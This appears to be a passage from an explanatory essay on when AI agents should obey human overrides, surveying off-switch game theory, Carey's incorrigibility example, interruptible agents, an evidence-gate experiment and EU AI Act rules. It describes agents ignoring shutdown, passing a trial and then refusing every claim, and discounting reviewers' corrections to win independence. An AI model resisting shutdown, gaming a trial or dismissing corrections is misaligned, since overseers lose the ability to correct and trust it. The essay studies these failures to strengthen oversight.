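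where each φ is a feature of the action, such as the length of a letter, and each θ is how much the person cares about that feature. The agent sees the features and has to infer the weights from the person's orders. People make mistakes, so the model assumes that they order each action with probability proportional to exp(value / β). When β is close to zero they nearly always order the best action, and when it is very large they choose almost at random.

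The agent's *autonomy advantage* is what it gains by using its own judgement:

Δ = average of (value of the agent's action − value of the action ordered)

Milli and colleagues prove that if an agent's model of a person is right, acting on its best estimate of the person's preferences never does worse on average than always obeying, and does better if the person makes mistakes. The agent eventually gains more from disobeying a less reliable person, but it also learns more slowly because that person's orders reveal less about their preferences.

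Suppose a claims handler tells an AI agent whether to send each customer a long or a short letter, and orders the long one 80% of the time. If the long letter is always better and the handler orders the short one only by mistake, an agent that always sends the long letter will be right every time, and an agent that follows orders will be right 80% of the time. But if the handler orders the short letter only for bereaved customers, for whom it is better, the agent that follows orders will be right every time and the other will be right 80% of the time. An agent whose data don't record bereavement can't tell which case it is in, because it sees the same orders in both.

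In simulations by Milli and colleagues, agents that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than agents that always obeyed. Agents with irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than agents that always obeyed. A developer who is unsure what reviewers care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period in which the agent obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain each one as a sensible choice. If it often can't, the agent keeps obeying. A trial of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. But the check would not catch the problem with bereaved customers, because a general preference for short letters would explain any order for a short letter. Milli and colleagues conclude that agents should eventually decide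 for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable.

### Overconfident and faulty agents

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a reason for an agent to accept being switched off: if it is unsure what people want, their decision tells it something. Suppose an action does good worth 1 with probability p and equal harm otherwise. Acting without asking is worth 2p − 1 on average. If a reviewer decides instead, and is wrong with probability e, the average is p − e. Asking is better when

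e < 1 − p

or in other words, when the reviewer is wrong less often than the agent would be. But the agent has to use its own estimates of both error rates. If it overrates itself, or wrongly concludes that the reviewer is biased, it will stop deferring when it most needs correction. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error.

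In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example in which a programming error makes an agent ignore an instruction to shut down. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the agent count the −50 outcome as +54, so it always takes the risky action, even when told to shut down. The −50 outcome then happens 5% of the time, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the person could gain in the other cases. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, the person can achieve an average of 0.9.

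Hard-coding fails if the agent can avoid situations where a person could stop it. Carey also shows how an agent could pass a trial period and still be dangerous. Suppose the insurer's software records "refuse" and "ask for more documents" as one action, "don't pay yet". During the trial, the reviewer always asks for documents, and the agent predicts "don't pay yet" perfectly. Once it works alone, it refuses every claim. Carey argues that the power to stop an agent should depend on a small piece of code that programmers can verify rather than on the agent's whole model of what people want.

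Even a sound agent with a rational user may do better by acting alone if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows which operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

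| User's computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without describing the code, the user should agree only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could always choose correctly, and the average would be 2.

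Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. This favours an agent that tells the reviewer what they may have missed and then accepts their decision. The proofs also show that limited communication can make the best strategy less deferential, so partial explanations are less dependable. The model covers a single decision by a perfectly rational person, so it leaves out reviewer bias.

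### Obeying now and learning later

An agent can obey an override without learning from it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it gets no reward. Trips outside therefore average only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from carrying boxes.

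Their solution is to treat the interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of as part of the task. Some learning methods already do this. After each action, the agent updates its estimate of that action's value towards

reward + γ × value of the next action

where γ is the weight on the future. A method called Q-learning uses the best available next action, even if a person forces the agent to do something else. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so a forced stop lowers the value of whatever came before it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning can still learn the best uninterrupted behaviour, and that a simple change lets Sarsa do so too. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy-gradient methods, a family widely used to train language models, also lack this property unless developers modify them.

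If people always stop the agent in the same situation, it may never find out what would have happened next, which is an example of the selective labels problem. The proof therefore requires that, early in training, the agent can ignore some requests to stop. The chance that it obeys then rises towards 100%. Few companies would accept a real stop button that the agent could ignore, so they would have to let it learn about such situations in a simulation or from other evidence.

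The theory also assumes that the agent's reward is correct. If a person stops an agent because its reward is wrong, an agent that learns nothing from the interruption will try the same thing again. Deleting interrupted cases from the training data doesn't help, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce its own bias. If the insurer deleted every small-clinic claim that B overrode, the remaining claims would make the agent look almost perfect, whichever explanation was true.

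The company could record each override a reviewer makes, apply it to the case at hand, and let the agent generalise from it only after someone has checked whether it was right.

### What the delay can cost

Waiting for evidence protects the agent from learning a prejudice, but it can leave a real fault uncorrected. Suppose the agent also decides 1,000 small-clinic claims that nobody reviews. The table shows how many it would get wrong under each explanation, assuming it could learn to decide exactly as B does.

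| What the agent does | Errors if the agent is faulty | Errors if B is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for evidence | 350 | 100 |
| Copies B at once | 0 | 290 |

Copying B prevents 350 errors if the agent is faulty and adds 190 if B is biased. Assuming all errors do equal harm, copying B at once is therefore better if the chance that the agent is faulty exceeds 190 / (350 + 190), or about 35%. A rule of always waiting would be wrong for a company that already had serious doubts about its agent.

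The company could instead stop the agent from deciding small-clinic claims alone while specialists check a few of the disputed ones, which might take only days. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends such graduated responses, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it and then shutting it down. Extra review takes staff time, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats how to use limited human oversight as a separate problem from inferring what people want.

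The amount of evidence needed to act on a correction should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose a pharmacist overrides a hospital agent that has recommended ten times the normal dose of a drug. If the error occurs once in 5,000 prescriptions, waiting for a statistical pattern could mean several more overdoses. One credible override should be enough to suspend that kind of recommendation, even though it may not be enough to retrain the agent. Suspending it can also harm patients who need the drug, so someone has to investigate quickly.

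Obeying a reviewer's overrides immediately can also harm customers. If B is prejudiced, B's overrides wrongly refuse 270 of every 1,000 small-clinic claims. Obeying the overrides without learning from them doesn't protect those customers, who need a quick appeal or a second reviewer before a refusal becomes final.

Unconditional obedience is easiest to defend when a person wants the agent to stop and stopping is safe, and harder when the person orders a new action, such as sending money to a friend's account. Even the right to stop an agent should be limited to certain people. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident, and Orseau and Armstrong leave it to designers to specify who can interrupt an agent and how. An agent can enforce these limits by checking a person's authority, without judging whether that person is biased.

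### Who should decide that a reviewer is biased

The agent under review is badly placed to judge its reviewer. If it misreads small clinics' invoices, B's correct overrides will look like errors, because the agent will check them using the same misreading. Carey's faulty agent is an extreme case because the error that makes correction necessary also makes the agent reject the correction.

The agent may also benefit from discounting corrections. If it gets more independence when its correction rate falls, classifying overrides as bias and leaving them out of the count would help it qualify. It wouldn't need to intend this, because training could favour any classification that led to higher scores. A developer whose sales depend on a low override rate has a similar conflict of interest, as does a manager who chose the system.

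Someone accountable for the quality of the decisions, but not for the agent's apparent success, should therefore make this one. That person could have specialists re-review a random sample of the disputed cases blind. The agent could still flag a suspicious pattern and explain why it seems suspicious. B should see the evidence and be able to respond, since B may have information the others lack or legitimately disagree about the policy. Any finding of bias should apply only to the kind of case the specialists checked, and the company should revisit it whenever the agent changes.

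The company also needs to keep the agent from interfering with this process. The Singapore Consensus recommends building override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with them. The same protection would make sense for the log of overrides and for any weights that determine how much each reviewer counts in training.

### Requiring evidence for an override

Another approach is to restrict what a reviewer can change. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested this with language models as both agents and reviewers. From seven policies, the agent had to choose the best one for everyone among those that respected a limit protecting one party. Under *broad override*, the reviewer's recommendation always took effect. Under an *evidence gate*, it took effect only if the reviewer correctly showed that the agent's choice broke the limit and that the replacement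 respected it. Software checked this evidence against the data. Ali applied both rules to the same reviews, so any difference in the results came from the rule.

Under broad override, both reviewers, the open-weight models Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones. The gate blocked all of these changes, as its design guarantees. But it also stopped the reviewers from improving choices that respected the limit but weren't the best available. The resulting loss was small on the policy tasks and large on a second set of tasks, where the agent chose public projects. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the gate changed the share of final choices that were the best available.

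| Tasks and reviewer | Agent's choice was the best | Agent's choice broke the limit | Agent's choice was acceptable but not the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen | +88.5 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Policies, Mistral | +88.5 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Projects, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Projects, Mistral | +40.6 | 0 | −87.5 |

The overall effect is the average of the rows, weighted by how often the agent makes each kind of choice. On the project tasks, with equal numbers of each kind, the gate made little difference for Qwen (+2.1 points, which could be chance) and hurt Mistral's results (−15.6 points). But it increased the share of final choices that respected the limit.

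Ali then let the reviewers keep, replace or escalate each of the agent's decisions. Qwen kept all 48 correct decisions, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct decisions with worse ones. Neither model escalated a decision.

The experiments used small models on artificial tasks with known answers, and the same model served as agent and reviewer in each run. The results provide little evidence about how often people would misuse a broad power to override. A human reviewer may also be right without being able to prove it in a form that software can check.

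A gate on overrides also means the reviewer must prove a fault before the agent has to give way, which is dangerous if the fault is new or hard to document. Putting the gate between the override and the training data would be safer. Each override would then take effect on its own case, but the agent would learn from it only once there was evidence for it. Ali did not test this arrangement.

### Oversight rules and false assurance

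Protecting a reviewer's power to override is worth less if the reviewer can't use it well. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, legislative proposals and other policy documents from around the world, and argues that most research finds people unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can therefore make a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for its errors to the junior employee who was supposed to catch them.

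Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would review that justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This standard sensibly puts the burden of proof on the agency, though it is demanding, and the hotline staff who caught faulty risk scores show that oversight sometimes works. A company that kept its reviewers while secretly discounting their corrections would create the false assurance Green describes, because the reviewers would still take the blame but have little influence on what the agent did next.

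*When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment*, which discusses research ethics committees, argues that adding a human reviewer can introduce new problems, such as a model that learns to flatter the reviewer.

The EU's AI Act protects the power to override an AI system more clearly than it regulates what the system learns from overrides. Article 14 lets overseers override a high-risk system "in any particular situation", and the European Commission's text also requires that they be able to halt it in a safe state. An evidence requirement that blocked a human overseer's override would be hard to reconcile with this. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

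*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how a system's design and setting lead people to rely on it too much.

If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. This wording fits an agent that trains on its own past decisions better than it fits a reviewer's biased corrections, which are not outputs of the system. The rule might cover those corrections once the agent has learned the bias and its own decisions have entered later training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies wider legal problems with Article 15.

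The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a 2026 amendment, recognises that harmful bias can also come from the organisations that use AI systems. It allows them, in exceptional cases and with safeguards, to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. This could help an employer check whether its reviewers override an agent more often in cases involving people of a particular ethnicity.

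The same amendment postponed Articles 14 and 15 until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Most high-risk systems in use by those dates will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
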